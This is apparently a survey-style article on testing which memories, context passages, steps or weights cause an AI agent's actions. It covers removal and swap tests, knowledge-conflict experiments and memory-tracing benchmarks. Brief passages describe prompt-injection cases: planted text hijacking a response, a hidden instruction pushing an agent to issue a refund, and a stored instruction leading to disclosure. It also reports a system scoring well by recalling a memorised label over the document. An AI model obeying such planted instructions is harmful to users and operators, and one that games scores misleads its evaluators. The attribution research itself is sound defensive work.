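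The judge credits an entry with an action only if the entry supplied something specific that no earlier source had supplied for the same purpose. This is a sensible rule for reading logs, but it can't identify the cause when the instruction file and the operator's message both call for pnpm. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their verdicts as observations of what happened in a run, which do not show what would have happened without the memory. Finding that out requires changing the memory and running the agent again.

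### Removal, insertion and swap

Let p(S) be the probability that the agent takes the action when the set S of memories is present and everything else (the model, the harness, the task, the state of the files) stays the same. Let N be all the memories under study that the agent actually had, and ∅ the case in which it has none of them. For a memory i:

removal effect = p(N) − p(N without i)

insertion effect = p({i}) − p(∅)

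A large removal effect shows that the action depended on the memory, given the other memories present. A large insertion effect shows that the memory is enough to produce the action without the others, but only with that model and harness, since both remain when the memory set is empty. Either effect can be large while the other is close to zero.

A swap test needs two agents that behave differently. Suppose agent A types pnpm and agent B types npm, and the experimenter replaces A's files with B's but leaves A's model unchanged. If A now types npm, its behaviour changed with the files. Swapping also works for weights, which can't be tested by deletion because an agent without weights does nothing. It also avoids a problem with deleting files, since an agent may behave oddly just because a file is missing.

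*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's written reasoning is swapped between prompts. The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked, and the agent was supposed to move only unlocked files. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the researchers gave it the locked version of the prompt with the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. In those pairs, the action followed the reasoning even though the history in the same context window showed that the file was locked.

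Each of these tests requires the experimenter to restore the agent to the moment before the action, since an agent that has already installed the packages faces a different task. In *DriftGuard* (2026), both branches of each comparison start from the same checkpoint, tool state, environment snapshot and random seed. A language model rewrites the suspect memory to neutralise the instruction, because deleting the whole entry would also remove facts the agent needs for the task. The researchers keep a pair only if the rewrite leaves the harmless content intact.

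The result can depend on what other information the agent is given. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers generated with and without one memory, and withholds the conversation history in both cases. This insertion test shows what the memory can do on its own, but not whether it made any difference in a conversation whose history already contained the same information.

### Two reminders for one habit

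Suppose an agent uses the right package manager with probability 0.10 when it has no reminder, 0.90 with the instruction file alone, 0.90 with the operator's reminder alone, and 0.92 with both.

If the file and the operator's reminder are both present, removing the file lowers the probability of the habit from 0.92 to 0.90, a removal effect of 0.02. If neither is present, inserting the file raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, an insertion effect of 0.80. The results are consistent, because the file can produce the habit by itself but adds little when the operator also gives the reminder.

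People who want a single number per memory often use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the memories one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes when it arrives. With two memories there are two orders. The file contributes 0.80 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes after the reminder:

φ(file) = ½ × (0.90 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.92 − 0.90) = 0.41

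The same calculation also gives the reminder 0.41. The two values add up to 0.82, the difference between having both reminders and having neither. The remaining 0.10 comes from the weights and whatever else the experimenter left in place.

The average conceals how the two memories combine. Here are three agents, also invented, with the same Shapley values:

| How the memories combine | Neither | File only | Reminder only | Both | Shapley value of each |
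|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Each adds its own part | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| The agent needs both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Suppose the habit is a bad one, and the operator deletes the file but keeps giving the reminder out of routine. The probability becomes 0.90 for the agent in the top row, 0.51 in the middle row and 0.10 in the bottom row. The deletion therefore has almost no effect on the top agent and largely removes the habit in the bottom one, although the Shapley value is 0.41 for all three.

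An interaction term tells them apart:

p(both) − p(file only) − p(reminder only) + p(neither)

It is −0.78 for the top row, zero for the middle row and +0.82 for the bottom row. A negative value means that the memories can substitute for each other, and a positive value means that they work only together. Computing it requires the same four conditions as the Shapley value, so anyone who has measured one can report the other without further measurements.

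The Shapley value also treats every order as equally likely. In a real project, the operator may have written the file because the reminders were becoming tedious. That history matters for deciding who should change what, but the calculation doesn't include it.

### A memory needs a reader

Models differ in how they use the same notes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, examined six memory systems with two different models in control. They report that the benefit of a memory system depends heavily on the model, and they describe memory operations that fail silently with open-weight models. A swap test that exchanges only the store, or only the model, can therefore mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents use pnpm with these probabilities:

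| | Files of agent A | Files of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model of agent A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Model of agent B | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The habit depends on A's model reading A's files, and one needs to test all four combinations of model and files to see this. Giving A's model the files of B causes a drop of 0.70, which suggests that the habit is in the files, while giving B's model the files of A causes a rise of only 0.05, which suggests that the files hardly matter. Both measurements are correct, but neither is enough to locate the habit. The difference between the two effects, 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, is again an interaction.

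The harness has to stay the same in all four cells, because a different harness may truncate the files or load them at a different time. It also matters who wrote the files, because if A's model wrote them for its own later use, swapping them transfers that model's habits of phrasing as well as the facts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a related comparison for question answering. The tester asks the model the same questions, about the same period, under three conditions: with its weights alone, with offline retrieval and with online retrieval. If the model fails with its weights alone but succeeds with retrieved documents, it was missing information. If it fails even when given the right documents, the problem is how it reads them.

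### The origin and the copy that acts now

Suppose the operator's message about pnpm was in Monday's transcript, and by Thursday the agent is reading a summary of that transcript. A test that removes the message will show no effect, while one that removes the summary will show a large effect, even though the summary mentions pnpm only because of the message.

Memory systems routinely produce such copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) ran a common type of memory system on a set of long conversations, and the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns. The model saw some of its older memories while writing new ones, so a detail could pass from one summary to the next. The paper also examined the code of mem0, a widely used system, and found that version 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

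Once an agent has summarised a record, deleting the original may have little effect. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the raw record left leakage from the summaries statistically indistinguishable from leakage when nothing was deleted. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, dropping the derived text, and replacing it with a redaction marker each reduced the leakage to zero. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports the same failure inside a running task, where the deleted information survived in the agent's earlier answer, summary, plan and cache. A selective repair removed it and required recomputing 133 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 1,235 for a full reset.

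An experimenter who wants to remove every copy of a memory first has to find them all, and searching for similar text will miss some. *MemCut* (2026) measured how much of a deleted fact could still be recovered after a clean-up. In 12 of 16 configurations, the facts that survived best were those that follow from a chain of relations, such as a person's link to a firm and the firm's link to a city. The entries that support such a fact name the right people and firms but share few words with the deletion request. So if removing a memory doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the experimenter may have missed a copy.

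To test where a behaviour originated, the experimenter restores the agent to its state before the harness wrote the summary, removes the message, lets the harness write its memories again, and then gives the agent the task. *ReplayLens* (2026) similarly alters a stored history, rebuilds the memory from it with the same writer and starting state, and compares the later actions. This is slower than deleting a line from a summary, but it shows how a habit got into memory, which an operator needs to know to prevent the next one. If the operator wants to stop the current habit quickly, the priority is finding which copy is driving it now.

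### How many runs a test takes

The model draws its output at random, so a single run with the file and a single run without it prove very little. For two probabilities p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm of the experiment is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For distinguishing 0.90 from 0.80, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per arm. In the package-manager example, a handful of runs would be enough to detect the insertion effect of 0.80. Detecting the removal effect of 0.02 would take about 3,200 runs per arm, so an experimenter who saw no difference after 50 could not conclude that the file had no effect. Even the 3,200 runs would test only one request in one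 project.

Published tests often use far fewer runs. *DriftGuard* makes three paired replays per memory and takes a majority vote. An agent that acts correctly with probability 0.90 will do so in all three runs 73% of the time, and one with probability 0.80 will do so 51% of the time. Three runs can therefore reveal a memory that reverses the agent's behaviour, but not one that shifts it slightly.

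Using the same random seed in both arms can reduce noise. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that a model on a local machine with a fixed seed and a single stream of requests produces exactly the same output each time. Models on shared servers may not, even with random sampling turned off, because the arithmetic varies slightly with how the server groups requests. The paper also notes that random draws are hard to keep matched once the two arms contain different text.

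The noise also affects comparisons of whole memory systems. In the 8,000 runs by Xu and colleagues, the success rates with memory were all within 0.4 percentage points of the average without memory. The success rates of four passes through the same tasks without memory ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%.

### Attribution to passages of the context

Testing every sentence in a long context window by hand is impractical, so researchers have automated the removal test. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set the pattern for much of this work. Their method takes a response that a model has already given and works as follows:

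1. It deletes a random selection of sentences from the context, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
2. It computes the probability that the model would give the same response to what is left.
3. After repeating this at least 32 times, it fits a linear formula with one weight per sentence. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter.
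4. The weight of a sentence is its attribution score.

In one example, 32 such deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 passes through the model and would have missed the influence of duplicated content, since deleting one of two sentences that say the same thing changes little. Random deletion removes both copies in about a quarter of the trials. But the linear formula gives each copy a single weight, which averages over the trials with and without the other copy, much as the Shapley value does.

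Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method against a known answer by planting text in the context to hijack the response. When the attack worked, the method correctly gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. A successful hijacking has one dominant cause, so this test is easier than one with two ordinary reminders for the same habit would be.

Later methods mainly reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time removal, for example by using a smaller model in place of the large one, and loses some accuracy. *TracLLM* (2025) searches a long context for the passages responsible. It still takes hundreds of seconds per response, according to *AttnTrace* (2025), a paper in the same line of work. Asking the model which passages it used would be quicker, but an attacker can plant instructions that make it cite the wrong ones.

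*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that does most of its computation in advance. A language model has many units called heads, each of which computes attention weights that govern how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Averaging the weights over all the heads gives poor attributions for some models, so the researchers used deletions in 2,000 training examples, about 64,000 passes through the model, to learn how much to rely on each head. Attributing a new response then takes less than half the time of one pass, and the results are about as good as those from repeated deletions. The method needs access to the attention weights, which rules out most models that run on a provider's servers.

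All these methods measure the probability of one exact piece of text. For an agent, it makes sense to use the command it ran, because a memory can change the wording of the explanation without changing what the agent does. The methods also test only what was in the context window. If no passage gets a high score, the weights are the obvious candidate, but deleting passages does not test them.

### Attribution to steps and components

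An agent's action may depend on a decision it made several calls earlier. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then calls the refund tool as a result of that decision.

Shah's software repeatedly returns to a chosen step, draws a new decision from the same model and lets the run continue. It can also edit the context at that step or substitute another model, so it can carry out all three tests. Redrawing the decision at an early, harmless step also changes the outcome, because every later decision is redrawn. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference.

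Shah checked the method on artificial runs with a known cause. In one of them, the failure required two steps to go wrong together, so the correct share for each was half of the total effect of 0.91. The software estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45. Scores for single steps from the same run added up to more than the total. Shah reports no accuracy figures for real failures, and his demonstrations use imitation tools because repeated runs with real ones could issue the same refund a hundred times.

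A coarser test is to switch whole components on and off. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for tool use, explicit reasoning, reflection, memory and planning, in all 32 combinations, with an 8-billion-parameter model. The Shapley value of memory was −0.016 on a set of questions that draw on several documents and +0.015 on school mathematics, while tool use scored 0.177 and 0.194. The best combination on the mathematics problems had three components and solved 43%, against 24% with all five. A value near zero for memory as a whole does not show whether a particular note had an effect, since helpful and harmful entries may cancel out. Testing notes separately in the same way would require more than a million combinations for twenty notes, because each added note doubles the number.

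*TRACER* (2026) avoids testing every combination by training a model to predict what would happen if the harness kept more of a given tool's output in the context. It then carries out the interventions to check the predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match), and the predicted direction was right 84% of the time. This is a better check than the one in *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), which compares its scores for planning, reasoning and action with ratings from another language model, because those ratings could be wrong too. The correlations in that comparison were between 0.67 and 0.81.

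### Tracing memory entries

When a memory system gives a wrong answer, the fault may have occurred months earlier, when the software extracted a fact badly or overwrote a correct one. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) modifies four memory systems to record every operation with its inputs and outputs. These records form a graph that links the original message, through each rewriting of a fact, to the final answer. A language model explores the graph, starting from the messages most likely to contain the answer, and identifies the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have fixed the answer.

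Human annotators had identified that operation in 160 failures. With GPT-5.4, the method found it in 38% of cases, and a variant that searches the records by keyword instead of following the graph found it in 46%. When the model was given a flattened log and asked which operation was responsible, it found the right one in 19%. Choosing which prompts to rewrite based on the method's attributions raised one memory system's score from 59.1% to 66.7%, whereas rewriting without attribution lowered it to 44.7%.

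The method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. It also relies on reasoning about what a correction would have done, because Deng and colleagues consider that rerunning everything downstream would take too many resources. It therefore produces a well-informed hypothesis about the cause, which a removal test could check.

| Method | What it scores | Cost | Result against a known answer |
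|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sentences in one context | At least 32 passes per response | Planted attack ranked first over 95% of the time |
| Attention-based successor | Words or sentences in one context | About 64,000 passes once, then less than half a pass each | Close to repeated deletion; no planted cause |
| Shah | Steps of a run | Many reruns per step | 0.44 and 0.45 where the truth was 0.455 each, in an artificial run |
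| *TRACER* | Tool outputs | Training a predictor; six replays per output to check it | Right direction 84% of the time |
| Deng and colleagues, graph version | Operations in a memory system | About 1.9 million tokens and 4 minutes per failure | Right operation in 38% of cases |
| Deng and colleagues, keyword version | Operations in a memory system | About 0.3 million tokens and 1 minute per failure | Right operation in 46% of cases |

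The percentages are not comparable, since finding a planted attack in one context is much easier than finding a bad update in a log of several megabytes. Few tests yet look at attribution to memory in particular. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) covers two memory benchmarks and notes that neither tests whether a memory caused a later action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) does address memory-driven actions, using eight hand-built runs that also include tool-driven ones.

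Newer benchmarks are adding cases, but some assume that each behaviour has one main cause. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) labels a primary cause for each behaviour, such as a stored instruction that later led an agent to disclose information. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) requires exactly one source for each question about an action. For the agent with two sufficient reminders, that format would require choosing either the file or the operator's message, and fixing only the chosen source would leave the habit at 0.90.

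## Experiments in which the weights and the supplied text disagree

Researchers give the model a text that contradicts something it learned in training, then see whether its answer follows the text or the training. They use this method because deleting the weights would leave no agent to test. They call the contradiction a knowledge conflict. The experiment is an insertion test in which the contradicting text is the added memory.

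### The standard design

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War. The passage supplied with the question said that the country declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the model answered "Germany". The researchers then replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again. The model still answered "Germany", whereas a model that relied on the passage would have answered "Taiwan".

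Over many such items, let p_o be the proportion for which the model gives the original answer and p_s the proportion for which it gives the substituted one. Then

memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

share following the text = p_s / (p_o + p_s) = 1 − memorisation ratio

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 30 of 100 altered items, the substituted answer to 50 and some other answer to 20. Its rate of following the text is 50/(50 + 30) = 62.5%. This formula excludes the 20 other answers, so a model that often hedges can get the same score as one that always gives the original or substituted answer.

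Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage. A correct answer could have come from the passage, so it doesn't show that the weights already held it. Many later studies therefore start with a closed-book baseline, in which researchers ask the question without any documents and treat the answer as coming from the weights.

These experiments need a baseline without the conflicting text, because a model that never learned a fact can appear to be following the prompt over its weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models and found that the smaller ones almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named someone else. But without the conflicting text, the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters got none of the authors right, so they had no memory for the prompt to override.

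### Two early studies with opposite results

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model that they trained further to answer questions from a passage. After training on one set of questions, it usually gave the substituted answer no more than half the time. After training on a set of questions about news, it gave the original answer for up to 75% of items. Larger versions gave the memorised answer more often than smaller ones.

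Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were partly to blame. If one replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the American capital, the result is a London that contains the Washington Monument, and the rest of the sentence still points to the original answer. They therefore built their conflicts differently:

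1. They asked the model the question closed-book and had it write down the background to its answer.
2. They chose a different answer of the same type, and ChatGPT wrote a fresh, coherent passage in support of it.
3. They discarded items whose passages did not clearly support the intended answers.
4. They showed the model its own background text as evidence and discarded the item if it now changed its answer. On one question set this happened with 3.9% of items for GPT-4 and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, so some of the "memories" were not firm to begin with.

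The eight models readily accepted a coherent false passage when it was the only evidence. When they also received a passage that agreed with their memory, they tended to keep their remembered answer. Incoherence can make a model less likely to accept a passage, which explains part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

### Rates on recent models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions about films, books, people and similar subjects. He first asked each question with no supplied text (closed-book). He then put a single false sentence before the question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In another condition, the conversation included the model's closed-book answer as its earlier reply, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The last three columns of the table refer to this condition.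 "Obscure" and "well-known" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Correct with no text | Followed the false text alone | Followed it after answering | Obscure subjects | Well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
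| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

The models got many of the questions wrong closed-book, so they may have followed the text because they had no correct answer of their own. Jeripity Venkata checked this in a variant where the prompt merely reminded the model of its earlier answer. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 98.3% of the questions it had got wrong and 98.2% of those it had got right, so lacking a correct answer does not explain its rate. Llama followed it for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right, so lacking a correct answer may explain part of its rate.

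GPT-5.5's fall from 98.4% to 84.0% measures the combined effect of the weights and the prompt history, because the remembered answer is now in both. The gap between obscure and well-known subjects is better evidence about the weights, because the prompts have the same form in both groups but the well-known subjects probably appeared more often in training.

These percentages count every question, including those where the model gave neither answer. DeepSeek gave neither 25.5% of the time after it had committed to an answer. The formula above excludes such replies, which raises the share of cases where DeepSeek followed the text from 53% to about 72%.

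*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter closed-book filter. From 150 examination-style questions in psychology, economics and health, it kept the 86 that were suitable and that all five models tested answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, even though they usually answered correctly without it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own answers most often.

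That test also included items from two older benchmarks, and only about a third of the replies mentioned any conflict. The conflict appeared more often in the reasoning of Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models than in their explanations to the user. Someone who reads only an agent's replies would therefore often miss that it had followed its memory file instead of what the model learned in training.

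At rates like these, an agent that acts against a factual note may well never have received it, as with the note about Dana.

### What moves the balance

The effect of familiarity in the table is fairly consistent. The odds that a model followed the text fell by 31% to 40% for each one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale of page views, although the result for Gemini did not hold in every check. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. They found a clear familiarity effect in 17 of their 31 models, but it was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. They suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may have learned even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly, or that their measure of name frequency does not match the model's training data.

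How often a fact changes may also affect whether a model follows the supplied text. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are less likely to follow the text on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and this predicts their behaviour better than popularity does. This is a problem for agents, which most need their notes for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. His questions are mostly about fixed facts, such as who directed a film, so both results may be right.

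Models follow a supplied text more often when it is plausible, and they flag problems with it less often. As the documents in the study by Luo, Rath and colleagues became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a problem fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The models themselves scored the documents' plausibility, and no subject experts checked the scores. In the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text, by a median of 19 percentage points.

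Part of this gain may have little to do with persuasion. Fouilhé and colleagues also put a paragraph about plant cells between the false capital and the question. Pythia-2.8B then followed the text 93% of the time, up from 29%. Results for other model families were inconsistent, and some Ministral models followed the text less often, by up to 39 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues showed that one passage supporting a model's memorised answer can be enough to keep the model to that answer. Agreement among sources that contradict the weights also makes a model less likely to rely on them. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 experiment in which models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

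In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, larger models relied more on memory, while the effect of the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant varied. This training lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family. In the Ministral family, it raised the rate by 20.9 points in models trained to follow instructions and lowered it by 5 points in models trained for reasoning. Longpre and colleagues reduced their model's reliance on memorised answers to a negligible level by including altered passages in the training data.

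The wording of the request had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata gave the models 100 of his questions with the same false sentences and told them to use only the document. Every answer that matched either the document or the model's own knowledge then followed the document. When he told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the share following the document dropped to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. Fouilhé and colleagues report that changing the form of the question, for example by starting it with "Of course", moved the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B (their abstract gives 80 as the maximum).

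A rate from one of these experiments therefore describes a model together with a prompt. An operator who changes one sentence in the standing instructions, say from "follow the project notes" to "check the project notes against what you know", may change whether the model follows the notes or its weights without altering either.

### Lev or Levni Yilmaz

The weights can also override the documents an agent was supposed to rely on. *ConvMem* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in MemAgent, a system that reads a long document in segments and rewrites a fixed-size memory after each one. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

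The question was whether Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green was the filmmaker known for animation. According to the paper, the document had "Lev Yilmaz", but the dataset's official answer was "Levni Yilmaz", which the paper calls a typo. MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz", which the scoring program marked correct. The paper's own system, which uses a model without such training, answered "Lev Yilmaz" and was marked wrong. The paper concludes that MemAgent gave a memorised label and ignored the document.

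This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a point, so it can't show how often this happens. The published case also omits the passage and a closed-book answer. "Levni" could be the filmmaker's full first name, which might have appeared in the model's original training data, before the reinforcement learning. One could separate these explanations by asking MemAgent the question with no document, then running the same harness with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If only the version trained with reinforcement learning answers "Levni", that training is the likely source.

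Still, this case shows that a score can hide where an answer came from. When a benchmark counts correct labels, an agent can score well by remembering them, and here the system that reported what the document said lost points for doing so.

### How people write to the weights after release

Developers and operators can change a released model's weights between uses, most directly by fine-tuning, which is continued training on new text. The text can be plain documents, from which the model learns to predict the next word, or questions with example answers. It can also include public writing about AI systems. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model trained on questions and answers may improve by learning the format of the answers rather than the facts. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025)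 summarises earlier studies, which found that stating each new fact in several different ways helps and that fine-tuning on questions about recent news taught models little.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition. As *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, this cuts the number of trainable parameters by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. If W is one of the model's matrices and x its input, the output changes from Wx to

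Wx + BAx

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer. An operator can keep a separate pair for each user or project and load the right one along with the shared model. This also makes a removal test on part of the weights possible, since the experimenter can run the agent with and without the addition.

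Targeted editing tries to change a single fact. It builds on the finding that certain layers of the network work somewhat like a lookup table, which Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *The AI Hippocampus*. An internal vector k that represents, say, "the capital of Poland" enters the layer, and the layer's matrix W turns it into a vector that makes the word "Warsaw" likely. To make the model say "London", one needs a new matrix that turns k into a different vector, v. A simplified version of the edit that a method called ROME makes is

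W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other input j, such as one representing another country's capital, the output changes by (v − Wk) times kᵀj/kᵀk. If j is at right angles to k, its output doesn't change. If j has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it, its output changes by 30% of (v − Wk). ROME's full formula chooses the direction of the edit to disturb common inputs less. Even so, Zhang and colleagues' survey of memory in language models reports that making many edits, together or one after another, readily causes unintended changes elsewhere. A related method, MEMIT, can edit tens of thousands of facts.

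Other editing methods, including SERAC, GRACE and WISE, put the changes in separate modules and leave the main weights unchanged, according to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026). Zhoubian and colleagues list drift and instability among the risks of designs such as Titans, whose parameters change during use.

### The same knowledge in the weights and in a store

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that a fact in the weights is harder to update and harder to trace to its source than a line in a file. But using a fact in the weights doesn't depend on a search, which could miss the line in the file.

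*In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents a method for writing new facts into a model's weights one after another, and tests it against retrieval on the same questions. Retrieval did better on questions about obscure subjects when each fact was a separate sentence in a clean index, but the weights did better when the index consisted of larger chunks of text, as in a typical commercial store. The weights' score was the same in both conditions, since they don't use the index. Answering from the weights also took about a tenth as many tokens per question.

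The paper also used questions that require two facts, such as which city a person's employer is in. A keyword search that returned three results found the necessary information for 86% of these questions. After the researchers added 200,000 irrelevant entries to the store, the figure fell to 68%. When the model with the facts in its weights also received one retrieved sentence giving the first fact (the employer), it correctly combined that with the second fact (the city) from its weights in 96% of cases.

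The 96% is thus a result for the weights and the store together, and it comes from a paper promoting its own method for writing to weights. It is also hard to attribute an answer to one or the other, because removing either the retrieved sentence or the edit to the weights would break the chain, as with the agent that needed both of its reminders.

### From single facts to habits

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with short answers that a program can match, but little of what an agent does has this form. For example, the agent described earlier, which types npm in a project whose instruction file specifies pnpm, may well answer correctly when asked which package manager the project uses and still type npm forty commands later. The file doesn't contradict any fact in the weights, so a test that compares answers from the weights with answers from the text would not detect a conflict.

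A comparable experiment on habits would run the agent on whole tasks without the file to find its default behaviour, then add the file and count the commands. Goals are even harder to test, because a goal often has no single opposite to put in the text, and an agent can pursue the same goal through many actions. The agent may also retrieve a stored preference and then not act on it, which is a different failure from relying on the wrong source.

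Some studies use more practical tasks. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applies the conflict design to code generation. Luo, Rath and colleagues also embedded their false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 more often did the work and corrected the error. Both behaviours keep the false claim from passing unchallenged, but only the second would give an operator the completed work.

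Those requests were still single exchanges, with no standing instructions and no harness. Jeripity Venkata's longest conversations had two turns. Neither study can show whether a rule that a model reads once at the start of a session still outweighs its training after hundreds of calls.

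## Experiments on prompt histories and scratchpads

Researchers study prompt histories to find out whether earlier text changes what a model does later. With scratchpads, they also have to find out whether the model uses the written reasoning to reach its answer, because it could work out the answer inside the network and write plausible reasoning alongside it.

### Habits picked up from a conversation

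Most tests of a model's memory consist of direct questions about something it read earlier. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, tested whether models act on earlier experience when nobody reminds them of it. Their benchmark has 100 items for each of three constructs from research on human memory:

- Procedural memory is the learning of a routine. The conversation gives a new rule with one to three examples, such as that a Ω b means 2a + b². After 10 to 15 misleading exchanges, the model has to apply the rule to a new case.
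- Priming is the influence of a theme. The model reads a vivid paragraph about, say, the deep sea, deals with a dull technical matter, and then invents names for a product. In a matched control, the first paragraph is dull as well. A second model scores how far the theme shows in the names.
- Classical conditioning is the learning of a warning sign. A cue repeatedly comes before a failure, and the model should avoid the failure when the cue returns.

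In one conditioning example, a user asks the agent three times to "run diagnostics". Each time the agent uses a tool called analyzer_v1, which returns an error. The same tool works when the user asks for a system status check. Two unrelated exchanges follow, and then the user asks the agent to run diagnostics on the database server. The agent passes if its first reply picks another tool or warns the user, and later corrections don't count. Each item is only about 500 tokens long and stays entirely in the context window, so a model can't fail because the harness left something out.

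Qin and colleagues tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Procedural memory | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |

No model exceeded 66% overall, while five doctoral students in computer science scored 100% on all three parts. The overall figure is hard to interpret because it averages two accuracies with a priming score, which is not an accuracy. Under the scoring guide, a priming score between 45 and 60 counts as strong influence, but it lowers the average as if the model had got about half the items wrong. A higher priming score isn't clearly better either, because models that showed more of the theme also broke more of the task's formatting rules.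 DeepSeek-R1 averages 73% on the two accuracies alone.

The models succeeded 17.6% of the time when experience called for stopping a default behaviour (inhibition), and 75.0% of the time when it called for preferring one option to another. They almost never avoided jargon (4%), but they usually chose the right directory (72%). Part of the gap may come from the clarity of the evidence, since an error message can identify the faulty directory while a confused user may not say which words caused the confusion. Only the priming items have a matched control, so a model that would have chosen the right directory anyway is still scored as having learned.

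Qin and colleagues also ran something close to an insertion test, in which they stored the essential rule or pairing for each item by hand in an external memory. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 35.7% to 76.0% on conditioning, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 69.7% to 70.0%. The smaller model apparently had trouble drawing the lesson from the history. DeepSeek-R1's remaining failures are harder to explain this way, since they persisted when the lesson was available in plain words.

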